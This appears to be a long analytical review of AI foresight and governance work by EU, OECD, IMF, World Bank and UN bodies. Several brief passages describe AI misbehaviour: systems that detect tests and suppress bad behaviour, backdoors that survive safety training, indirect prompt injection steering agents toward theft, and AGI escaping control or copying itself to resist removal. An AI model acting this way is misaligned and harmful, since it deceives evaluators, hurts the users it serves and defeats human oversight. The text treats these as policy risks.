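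Still, some decisions need a long horizon. A 30-year-old who retrained in 2025 will be 45 in 2040, with more than 20 years of work left, and a new research institute may take a decade to produce results. Officials have to make such decisions whether or not anyone can predict that far ahead. Vague scenarios also go out of date more slowly than precise ones. No test result could make "AI disrupts most jobs" outdated, but new measurements had already done so to the OECD's stall scenario before its publication.

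### Testing a policy against the set

Defenders of the workshops reply that the scenarios are meant to test policies rather than predict the future, and that even an unlikely scenario can expose a weak policy. This is a good reply if someone tests policies against the scenarios, and the Commission's five scenarios make that easy to try.

The final report's priorities include wider use of AI. Suppose the Commission proposed to subsidize small firms' subscriptions to today's generative AI systems.

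| Scenario | Likely result of the subsidy |
|---|---|
| European breakthrough | Firms gain experience but have tied their software to a technology that is about to be overtaken |
| Safety first | Firms may have to replace systems that no longer meet the public's demands |
| Rearmed EU | Firms gain experience, although infrastructure and training matter more |
| AGI networks | The subsidy does well, because Europe benefits mainly by using systems from elsewhere |
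| AI winter | Firms have paid to install systems that never become reliable enough |

The subsidy is clearly a good idea in only one of the five scenarios. An official might respond by spending the money on staff training and better company data instead. Firms could still use both if they switched to a different technology, and good data would be useful even in an AI winter. The official can see that this option is safer without knowing which scenario is most likely.

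The entries in the table are judgments, and another official could fill them in differently. The test also depends on which futures are in the set. None of the five scenarios, as Cuhls describes them, includes a disaster caused by AI from which Europe cannot recover. A policy meant only to prevent such a disaster would therefore appear to have drawbacks and no benefits in every row, and an official who relied on the test would reject it.

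## Outlook reports from the Commission and the European Parliament

Much of the EU's foresight on AI is desk research that does not involve scenarios. Officials read studies, count companies and patents, and describe the trends they think will matter for policy. They publish the results as long outlook reports, yearly policy papers or short briefings. This work covers many more subjects than a two-day workshop can, and often connects them to existing law. But most of it describes a single future, in which present trends continue, without estimating how likely that future is.

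### Who does the work

The Joint Research Centre writes the most detailed reports. The Commission's Secretariat-General, which coordinates the other departments for the President, leads the annual Strategic Foresight Report. In the Parliament, the Scientific Foresight Unit of the European Parliamentary Research Service works for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The panel's members, who are politicians, choose the subjects, and the unit's staff or outside researchers write the reports. The ESPAS network produces a global trends report about every five years, most recently in 2024.

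### The Generative AI Outlook Report

The Joint Research Centre launched its *Generative AI Outlook Report* in Brussels on 13 June 2025. Güell Paule (2025), in *GenAI*, announced it as the centre's first outlook report on the technology. More than 70 authors wrote it, and colleagues in 12 Commission departments commented on it. The editors used the centre's own language-model platform to combine the contributions and harmonise the style, then checked the text themselves. The uniform style makes the report easier to read, but it also makes it harder to notice where the authors disagreed.

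The table of contents lists none of the "future scenarios" promised in the executive summary. The chapters cover technology, the economy, society, regulation and five fields of use, such as healthcare and the public sector. The report draws on published research, surveys, news monitoring and the centre's own database of organisations. It sets no end date for its outlook, and most of the trends it discusses are things developers had just released or planned to release within the year.

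The database covers research papers, patents, and business and investment activity since 2009. It contains more than 72,000 organisations, of which 60% are Chinese, 12% American and 7% from the EU. The EU comes second to China in research papers but has only 2% of patent filings, against China's 80%. The JRC counts only the first filing for each invention, so an invention protected in ten countries counts once.

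These figures count OpenAI and a laboratory with a single paper equally, as one organisation each. Comparing computing power gives a different result. On a list of 500 AI supercomputers that the JRC cites, China has just over 200, the United States 134 and the EU about 50, but the United States has by far the most computing power. One American machine, xAI's Colossus, has up to 200,000 AI chips, while all the EU's machines on the list have 122,000 in total.

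Which of these numbers matters most depends on how AI develops. If larger models keep getting better, as in the OECD's continuing scenario, the shortage of chips may be Europe's most serious problem. If progress stalls, good researchers and companies that know how to use existing models could matter more. The JRC writes that the EU would need significant investment to narrow the computing gap, and also calls for work on smaller, more efficient models. Both are sensible, but a government that can't afford both needs to know which scenario each one suits.

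Some technical details are unreliable. The authors say large models have hundreds of trillions of parameters, the internal values that developers adjust in training, but the leading model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company they discuss, had 671 billion.

### Four trends and the law

In the most forward-looking part of the report, the JRC identifies four trends and the policy questions that each one raises.

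| Trend | What is new | Expected benefit | Questions for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI | Systems pursue goals and take actions with little supervision | Faster research and office work | Who is liable for harm, and what counts as an employee? |
| Multimodal AI | One system handles text, images, sound and other data | Services for more languages and users | How should copyright law treat training data? |
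| Reasoning | Systems work through a problem in steps | Better decisions in science and law | Will people lose their own skills? |
| Explicability | Methods trace why a system gave an answer | Justified trust in healthcare and finance | Are the explanations themselves accurate? |

The evidence for these trends varies in quality. In the passage on reasoning, the authors mention research by Meta and then an "AI Stem Cell" technology, citing only a company press release for the latter. Early signs of change often have weak evidence, so a horizon scan that left out every doubtful claim would miss some important ones. The authors do not rate the evidence for each trend, though doing so would help readers.

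The JRC is more critical about testing. It warns that nobody fully understands how capable or safe generative AI is in real use, a lack of understanding it calls "unacceptable" in fields such as aviation. It describes human uplift studies, in which some people attempt a potentially harmful task with ordinary tools and others also have AI. The difference in their results shows how much the AI helped. The JRC cautions that neither these studies nor deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour can prove a system safe. It expects a growing need for "super-human evaluation", meaning tests of abilities beyond those of people and of dangers that people could not notice. The OECD's capability scales do not cover such abilities, since they end at human level.

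The report is probably most useful to officials for explaining how the law applies to generative AI. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the JRC shows where generative AI fits. Most chatbots are in the limited-risk level, and their providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. A generative system can also be part of a high-risk product, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. The Act bans harmful manipulation.

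One example of a banned use, which the JRC takes from draft Commission guidelines, is a system designed to detect tests and stop its bad behaviour until they are over. This is close to a central worry in the debate about losing control of AI, although the system in the example is designed to cheat, and a model might also learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. The JRC covers a related danger under cybersecurity, citing experiments in which hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model survived later safety training.

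### How the trends combine

The report covers a wide range of developments but describes most of them separately, so it can miss how they interact. In the section on security, the JRC explains indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file and an AI system that reads it obeys them. A later section describes agents that carry out office work independently. The two developments are more dangerous together because an agent can act on the hidden instructions. The section on agents mentions cybersecurity as a concern but does not examine this combination.

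Suppose that 1,000 town halls each use AI to process 500 documents a day. One document in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, and the AI obeys them one time in ten, so five attacks succeed each day. They would produce five misleading summaries if the AI only writes summaries, but could lead to five thefts if it can approve payments. With better defences, the AI might obey only one time in a thousand, which would mean one successful attack every 20 days.

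An author writing scenarios about those town halls would have to decide how much freedom the agents have and how good the defences are. A useful set would include at least one future with independent agents and poor defences. An outlook report differs from a scenario set mainly because its authors can describe both trends correctly without making those decisions. Scenario authors also have to consider futures in which a trend stops or reverses, while a list of trends tends to include only what is already growing.

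The paper rarely indicates how likely a development is. The executive summary predicts "substantial productivity gains" and new jobs, while the abstract warns of labour disruption. Both could happen, but the paper does not indicate which effect is likely to be larger, or when.

Statements about present limits can also go out of date quickly. The JRC reported in June 2025 that AI could carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for security weaknesses) on simpler targets, but that sophisticated attacks still needed people. It did not discuss when that might change. By November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the EU's current problems, alongside Russian attacks and extreme drought. A scenario in which AI could break into computers without human help would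 have given officials a reason to prepare earlier, even without a date.

### The Strategic Foresight Reports

The Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports contain less technical detail but have more political weight. Each is a formal communication to the other EU institutions, so it represents the Commission's own view, although it does not make law. The Commission has published one every year since 2020, except in 2024, an election year. According to Damen (2025), in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, the reports examine both the future and current EU priorities. These purposes can conflict, because an institution has little reason to publicise a future in which its present priorities prove wrong.

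The European Commission published its *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, titled "Resilience 2.0", on 9 September 2025. The report covers many kinds of turbulence, and AI is only one of its subjects. CADE's *The EU’s 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary of the passages on digital technology, reports that the Commission considers frontier AI, the most capable kind, to be advancing faster than any previous technology. The Commission expects frontier AI to change manufacturing, healthcare and energy and to create new security problems. It also regards Europe's dependence on a few foreign companies for services such as cloud computing as a strategic risk, and proposes that Europe build more of its own technology.

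If frontier AI is advancing faster than any earlier technology, the most useful question for a foresight report is probably how capable it might become. Depending on a foreign company for a writing assistant is a nuisance, but depending on one for systems that do most of a country's office work could threaten the economy. Both support the Commission's conclusion, though they justify very different amounts of spending.

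The Commission called the 2025 report transitional. From 2026, annual reports were to analyse the major trends, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to be proactive and anticipate crises*. The JRC's EU Policy Lab returned to narrative scenarios in *Democracy under pressure*, published in June 2026. Staff worked with some 90 experts to identify signs of change and wrote four accounts of how European democracy might cope with AI, digitalisation and changing public expectations.

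### What the Parliament's researchers ask

STOA's two-page notes often start from a single "what if" and take a legislator a few minutes to read. They need to show only that a possibility deserves some thought, not that it is likely. *What if generative AI is reaching its limits* (November 2025) considers the possibility that familiar weaknesses of generative AI will remain even with more data, more processing power or smarter training. Large amounts of money and political capital depend on such improvements fixing these weaknesses. The note then looks at less prominent approaches to AI that might overcome them and could give the EU a competitive advantage.

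STOA's argument resembles both the OECD's stall scenario and the Commission's story for 2040 in which European researchers find a better technology. Within about three months of its publication, AI had passed the ceiling that the OECD's stall scenario set for software tasks. This weakens the case for basing a budget on an early plateau, but it does not refute STOA's point, since a model can become much better at programming and still invent facts or fail to learn from experience.

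The note also leads to a different spending priority from the JRC's figures on supercomputers. Europe should be cautious about buying hundreds of thousands of chips to train bigger models if those models will not fix the main weaknesses, but if they will, funding alternative approaches may be a poor substitute for buying chips. Parliamentarians could read the two publications five months apart and find each one reasonable without noticing that they assume different futures. A set of scenarios would present both futures together. For a legislator who relies on short notes, the best remedy would be a companion note on what happens if generative AI does not reach its limits.

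STOA has also commissioned scenarios as part of a study of generative AI and open science, the practice of making research freely available. The scenarios describe how scientists might exchange their work by the mid-2030s. Experts, including researchers, funders, ethics specialists, journalists and people from publishing, each wrote a scenario from their own position in the research system rather than agreeing on a shared set.

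This method protects unusual ideas, because no group has to approve them. It also gives readers some idea of what each profession fears or hopes for. But the stories may not differ systematically. Suppose a publisher imagines strict copyright rules and weak AI, and a funder imagines loose rules and powerful AI. If research does better in the second story, readers can't tell whether the rules or the technology made the difference. They would need a third story with loose rules and weak AI, which may not exist. Four scenarios, one for each combination of strict or loose rules and weak or powerful AI, would be more useful for testing a copyright policy.

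### AGI and human control

The EU's outlook work covers AGI unevenly. The Commission ordered a paper entirely on AGI before the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had met. That paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), was, according to its title page, a "rapid exploration" to help the Commission plan Horizon Europe, its research funding programme, for 2025 to 2027. Glenn runs the Millennium Project, a foresight organisation that was developing ideas for the global governance of AGI at the same time. His starting point was that governments and bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO had already agreed on values and principles for narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks.

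The Parliament's researchers had taken up the subject even earlier. After a workshop in October 2017, they published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), four essays by writers from different disciplines who disagreed about the answer. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) explained that the debate needed technical experts, who understand what is possible and where control mechanisms reach their limits, and social scientists, who understand how technology develops in society. In 2024, members of the OECD's group were still asking for disagreement to be preserved, and printing opposing essays together is a simple way to do that.

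STOA's *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019), a briefing by Philip Boucher, covers the AI of its day and then longer-term developments that "may never happen". Boucher contrasts tools for diagnosing cancer, which already existed, with self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences centuries later, a future he considers speculative and unlikely. He wants people to argue about specific technologies, because the word "AI" covers things with almost nothing in common. This is good advice for a debate about hospital software, but it is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same system can summarise a patient's notes and, a few versions later, plan and carry out long tasks by itself.

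More recent reports treat AGI as less remote but give it little space. In an undated paper on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity, ESPAS says that better performance in programming and scientific reasoning is adding to the momentum towards AGI. The JRC's section on trends has one sentence on a possible "trajectory toward generalised intelligence", followed by concerns about infrastructure, interoperability and governance. That sentence cites a March 2021 report by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, published more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The JRC had much newer evidence on every other trend in the section.

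The JRC asks who would be responsible if an independent AI system caused harm, and suggests that the EU may need to rethink its liability rules. Liability law works when a victim can sue and a company can pay, so it is a poor remedy for a system that nobody can switch off, or for damage larger than any company could cover.

Some outside researchers want the Commission to treat AGI as a subject in its own right. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written by the Centre for Future Generations with RAND Europe and several universities and research institutes, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The paper says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It urges the Commission President to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Such a report would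 need scenarios as well as trends, because Europe would need very different preparations if a single American company built AGI in 2030 than if dozens of developers around the world reached it in 2040.

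## Economic models with alternative AI assumptions

The Joint Research Centre expects substantial productivity gains from generative AI but does not estimate their size. Economists at the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have tried to estimate it. (The IMF and the World Bank belong to the UN system but have their own governing boards.) Many of their estimates depend on the same short calculation, which uses the time AI saves on a single task to estimate the effect on a whole country's productivity.

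### From one task to a national economy

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI's effect on productivity in the G7 countries over the ten years to 2034. It multiplies three numbers: how much more productive AI makes people at a task, the share of tasks it can help with (exposure), and the share of firms that use it (adoption).

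These OECD economists assume a 30% gain per task, an average of the most precise experimental results. Individual studies found gains ranging from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. To measure exposure, the economists use earlier ratings of whether a 2023 language model could make each task in an American database of occupations much faster. A broader version of the ratings includes tasks that would also need extra software built on those models. In finance, IT, publishing and professional services, 50–80% of tasks are exposed, depending on the version, compared with about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction.

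Only firms that use AI regularly in their core business count as adopters, so a company whose staff sometimes draft an email with a chatbot does not. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as it did for earlier technologies. According to their slides, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adoption rose by 23 percentage points for electricity, 40 for computers and the internet, and 60 for mobile phones.

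If half of all tasks in the United States are exposed to AI and 60% of firms use it in 2034, about the highest adoption the OECD economists project, the gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09. The country then produces 9% more from the same labour and capital, which is growth of about 0.87% a year over ten years. Output per hour of work grows faster, because more productive firms also invest in more equipment. If capital receives a third of national income, the usual adjustment is to divide by two-thirds, which gives 1.3% a year.

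This equals the OECD's highest result for the United States. The match is only a rough check, because the 50% figure is illustrative and the OECD economists work sector by sector.

### Results for the G7

The ranges in the table show the differences between countries within each scenario.

| Scenario | AI capabilities assumed | Adoption follows | Added labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
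|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Language models of 2023 | Electricity | 0.2–0.4 |
| Medium | The same models with extra software | Computers and the internet | 0.5–1.0 |
| Rapid | The same models with extra software | Mobile phones | 0.8–1.3 |

Labour productivity in OECD countries grew by 1.2% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*, so the highest estimated gain would roughly double that rate. That gain is also close to the about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year that computers and the internet added in the United States during the 1990s boom.

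The United States and the United Kingdom gain 0.4–1.3 points, depending on the scenario, and Italy and Japan gain 0.2–0.8. The gains differ partly because the five most exposed sectors produce about a quarter of American output and 23% of British output, but only around 15% in Italy, Japan and Germany. Expected adoption by 2034 is also higher in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany (30–60%) than in France, Italy and Japan (15–50%).

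Comparing Germany with Italy suggests that adoption matters a great deal. Their exposed sectors are about equally small, yet the investment publisher IPE's *Macro brief* puts the top of the OECD's range for Germany at 1.1 points, compared with Italy's 0.8. The OECD's revisions also suggest that adoption matters. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the forerunner of the G7 study, gave main estimates of 0.4–0.9 points for the United States. The top of the range rose to 1.3 in the G7 study, for which the economists had revised their adoption figures.

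Even the rapid path may underestimate how quickly firms will adopt AI. IPE reports that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Nine more years at that pace would bring the share to about 78%, although IPE's figure may include more casual use than the OECD's measure does.

### The same formula with other inputs

Other economists have used similar reasoning and reached very different results. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, compare two of these estimates. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assumes that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, that using it is profitable in 23% of those, and that it cuts their labour costs by 27%. Multiplied together, these give 1.2%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 60%, 50% and 40% for the same three figures, which gives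 12%.

The published ten-year gains are smaller, at 0.7% and 6.8%. Both are about 57% of the simple product, as one would expect if the economists also multiplied by labour's share of costs, a step that Cerutti and colleagues leave out. The OECD economists skip this reduction on purpose, arguing that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer, so AI saves capital as well as labour. That choice alone makes their estimate about three-quarters higher than if they counted only labour.

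### Gains in richer and poorer countries

Cerutti and colleagues estimate how the gains from AI would differ across regions. They scale each region's productivity gain by its exposure to AI, its access to the technology and its preparedness, which they measure with an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They then put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment and interest rates.

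For example, in the sector that covers most services and construction, exposure is 0.47 in low-income countries and 0.67 in the United States. Preparedness is 0.35 in low-income countries and 0.77 in the United States. With equal access, the productivity gain in low-income countries is about 32% of the American one, since (0.47 × 0.35) / (0.67 × 0.77) ≈ 0.32.

The table shows how much AI adds to GDP after ten years if every region has full access. The high and low cases differ in the productivity gain that the economists assume at the start.

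| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| World | Nearly 4% | 1.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly higher US figures, 5.6% and 1.9%.) Low-income countries gain half as much GDP as the United States, although their productivity gain in services is only a third as large. Trade and investment probably spread some of the benefits. Yıldırım (2026), who extends the OECD's method to trade, finds that countries benefit from AI progress abroad through cheaper imports, but that those adopting too little AI themselves risk losing competitiveness in the sectors where it matters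 most.

In another IMF scenario, export restrictions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of every emerging economy except China. Their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap between rich and poor countries but does not close it.

Because the three factors multiply, doubling a country's access helps it as much in this model as doubling its preparedness. By contrast, Imam and Temple (2026) argue in another IMF paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, that a poorer country's ability to put new knowledge to work matters more for catching up than its access to AI, and that a technology can spread widely without closing productivity gaps. If they are right, cheap chips and subscriptions will do little for a country whose firms and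 schools cannot use them.

According to the UN Development Programme (UNDP) report *The Next Great Divergence*, nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. That share does not alone show convergence, because most of the world's people live there too. Two in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with only about 5% in many poor ones. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), UNDP warns that inequality between countries could grow again without strong policies.

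### Larger and faster changes

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) uses a wider range of assumptions. It starts from global productivity growth of 0.8% a year and adds AI's effect from 2026 to 2039. The last column of the table shows each rate compounded over those 14 years.

| Scenario | Productivity growth a year | Total by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effect from AI | 0.8% | 12% |
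| Midpoint of published estimates | 1.4% | 21% |
| Optimistic estimates | 1.8% | 28% |
| Transformative | 2.7% | 45% |

In the transformative scenario, the 2030s would have the fastest global growth since the 1970s. But the World Bank chose 2.7% because it matches the strongest ten-year productivity growth previously observed, so even this scenario assumes that AI will not raise productivity growth above its past peak. The Bank also assumes that poor countries will gain as much as rich ones, which it acknowledges is especially optimistic.

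The IMF had already published scenarios that were not limited by historical precedent. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the IMF's magazine, considers business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five years. AGI here means AI that can perform every human work task. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, gives each scenario a probability of more than 10%.

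Korinek's scenarios use a model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, which describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people. In the business-as-usual scenario, displaced workers move to new jobs that are, on average, more productive. In both AGI scenarios, output grows much faster because a shortage of workers no longer limits it, and wages rise at first, then collapse as machines become able to do everything that people are paid for. Growth in the scenarios reaches 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, which would double an economy in a little over four years.

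In December 2025, the IMF and Korinek's research initiative held a workshop where about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios. Both assumed human-expert-level AI within five years, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). In both, AI and robots could do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The scenarios differ in how quickly societies adopt them.

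In the slower scenario, regulation, job protection and public distrust hold back adoption, and in 2027 investors lose faith in AI companies' optimistic projections. In "runaway diffusion", robots build more robots and some firms have no employees. Barhoumi and colleagues give no growth figures for either scenario. They recommend taxing economic rents more effectively and making social protection less dependent on having a job, because governments would collect less tax on wages just as more people needed support.

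### Does the OECD's range cover accelerating progress?

The G7 study's estimates do not cover the OECD scenario in which AI progress accelerates and AI matches people at most or all mental work by 2030. The table repeats the rough American calculation with more generous inputs.

| Exposed tasks | Firms using AI | Gain per task | Added labour productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 60% | 30% | 1.3% |
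| Half | All | 30% | 2.1% |
| All | All | 30% | 4.0% |

Adoption alone therefore cannot close the gap. The exposure ratings are based on language models from 2023, and the 30% comes from experiments in which people did the work with AI's help. In the accelerating scenario, AI could do many tasks without people. If AI did half of all tasks at negligible cost, and people spent all their time on the other half, output per hour would double. If that happened over ten years, output per hour would grow by about 7% a year.

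*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario with a similar pace. In it, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, or about 7% a year if the gain builds up over four years.

The G7 study is closest to the OECD scenario in which progress stalls, though even that scenario holds AI at its 2025 level rather than its 2023 level. "Rapid" in one OECD paper refers to how quickly firms adopt AI, while "accelerates" in another refers to how capable AI becomes, so an official could easily mistake the two for the same future. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that AGI could bring much faster growth, but they had good reason to use measured gains, since nobody has yet measured AGI's effect on a firm's productivity. Even if AI accelerates, the economy could stay within their range if adoption is slow enough.

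### What the calculation leaves out

The task formula is useful for comparing policies on AI adoption. A finance ministry can use it to estimate the gain if 50% of firms used AI instead of 30%, or to see why the same increase would be worth more in banking than in farming. It is much less useful when the list of tasks itself changes, because it includes only the work people do today and leaves out the value of a new medicine or an occupation that does not exist yet.

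It also treats AI as a one-time improvement. In the worked example, productivity is 9% higher in 2034, and if nothing else changes, the extra growth then stops. AI that speeds up research could keep raising the growth rate. An extra percentage point of growth a year adds 10% to output after one decade and 35% after three. Barhoumi and colleagues note that automated AI research could produce explosive growth, or only limited growth if good ideas become harder to find and results still take time to check.

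Politics could change the outcome in either direction. The model used by Cerutti and colleagues does not explicitly include unemployment or track inequality within countries, so it cannot show whether displaced workers would vote to restrict AI. Participants in the IMF workshop thought resistance might be strongest in rich countries, where more jobs are exposed to AI. This could reduce the advantage those countries have in the model.

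Financial effects might arrive before productivity gains. Barhoumi and colleagues mention existential risk when discussing these effects. People who expect to be much richer soon, or who fear they may not survive, have less reason to save, so either belief could raise interest rates. Higher rates would make government debt more expensive before AI had brought in any extra tax revenue. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in current interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon.

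## Reports by UN advisory and scientific panels

Economic models need measurements that don't exist for some of the largest questions about AI. The United Nations has addressed such questions by asking panels of experts to assess the evidence. The experts read existing research, discuss what it supports and publish a text that most of them can accept. They can consider laboratory experiments, court cases and economic forecasts together, but readers see only the agreed wording. A survey can show the range of opinion and a set of scenarios can present each opinion separately, but a panel has to fit its members' views into a single text. This can hide large disagreements, since a member who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and another who puts it at 40% can both agree that it "may" happen.

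### The Advisory Body's diagnosis

The 39 members of the High-level Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023. More than 2,000 people took part in the consultations that followed, according to the United Nations' *Final Report*. Over 500 experts joined 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects, and organisations and individuals made more than 250 written submissions. The members held over a hundred online discussions and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore.

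"Governing AI for Humanity", the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, concluded that AI governance had gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, it counted the countries taking part in seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD AI Principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The 118 include 48 of Africa's 54 countries and none of the 29 in the UN's Western European and Others Group.

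The choice of initiatives partly determines this result. One of the seven is a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could have joined them all. The members left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which would have sharply reduced the count of 118. The figure counts countries outside a set of mostly rich countries' initiatives, which is a real problem but a narrower one than exclusion from all talks about AI. Later writers dropped this distinction. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) states that the 118 countries have taken part in no influential international process on AI governance.

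The coordination gap is the risk that separate initiatives will produce incompatible rules. It also exists inside the UN, where no single agency deals with all of AI, though many deal with part of it. The implementation gap is the difference between what governments and companies have promised and what they do, which arises because compliance is often voluntary.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations.

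| Recommendation | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare approaches |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find what is missing |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share expertise, computing power and data |
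| Global fund for AI | Help countries that cannot otherwise obtain computing power, data and testing tools |
| Global AI data framework | Agree on principles for the data used to train AI |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

There is a clear case for a standards exchange because four international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards between them by mid-2024, up from 3 by 2018, but had not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The fund is deliberately modest because the members thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest companies struggle to get. They suggested paying for small and medium-sized models instead, for example to train farmers in their own language.

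### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

None of the seven recommendations would let the UN inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. The Advisory Body considered stronger institutions but decided not to propose one yet. During the consultations, its members met people who expected AI to bring boundless goods and others who feared unemployment or even human extinction. The members wrote in their report that they did not know which future was more likely, so they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. They also knew how hard it is to build a large international institution.

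The members proposed a light structure that governments could strengthen later. If risks became more acute, they said, governments might need a body with more money and authority that could monitor AI developers, verify what they report and enforce rules. The members pointed out that governments had created regimes to limit chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as those weapons became more powerful.

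This is a reasonable way to avoid building the wrong institution, but it depends on recognising the right moment. In their summary, the members do not define "more acute" or say who would decide when that moment had come. They could have given an example, such as an independent test showing that an AI system can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Governments could then have debated the threshold before any company had a product that crossed it.

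The nuclear precedent also shows how long it might take to set up an AI agency. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in September 2024 would open in the spring of 2028, and one proposed at the end of 2026 would open in mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out superintelligence by then. Scenarios with different dates would have shown that superintelligence might arrive before the agency opened, but the Advisory Body wrote none.

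### The AGI report for the Council of Presidents

In 2025, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* called on the UN to start examining the idea of an agency at once. Another group of experts wrote the paper for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn, who had written the European Commission's AGI paper in 2023, chaired the group. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risks.

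The report has less official standing than its title page might suggest. Former presidents have experience and contacts but cannot put a resolution to a vote. Neither the member states nor the Secretary-General commissioned the report, so citing it as the UN's position on AGI would be misleading.

The experts argue that existing principles deal mainly with narrower forms of AI and that AGI could arrive within a few years. They name six dangers. AGI could escape human control and do irreversible damage, help people make weapons of mass destruction, expose critical infrastructure to attack, concentrate power and make the world less stable, or threaten humanity's existence. The sixth danger is that humanity would miss out on the extraordinary benefits of AGI if the transition were badly managed. Including this danger makes the case for control acceptable to governments that mainly want those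 benefits.

The experts ask the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI to consider four proposals. A global observatory would track progress and give early warnings. An international system of best practices and certification would establish which systems are secure and trustworthy. A framework convention, a treaty that governments can add detailed protocols to later, would set shared objectives and limits. The UN would study whether an AGI agency would be feasible.

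Glenn's group and the Advisory Body reached different conclusions partly because they had different questions to answer. The Advisory Body had to cover everything from farming to copyright, and could treat extreme outcomes as one uncertainty among many. Glenn's group had to consider what the UN should do about AGI in particular. Several of its members were already well known for their concern about AGI, so the group's agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

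However, the proposal for a feasibility study does not depend on whether they are typical. A study would cost much less than an agency, and could save a year or more if governments later decided they needed an agency. A treaty is harder to justify this way, because negotiators would have to agree on limits for a technology that experts still disagree on how to define.

### How the Scientific Panel worked

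The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025, following the Advisory Body's first recommendation. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. By nationality, 15 belong to the Western group, 10 to Asia and the Pacific, 8 to Africa, 4 to Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 to Eastern Europe. The Western share is smaller than in the Pulse Check, where it was half, but about two and a half times that group's share of member states.

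Most members are computer scientists. Others include economists, doctors, a philosopher and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Some have worked in the industry, including Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. All members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for much of the work.

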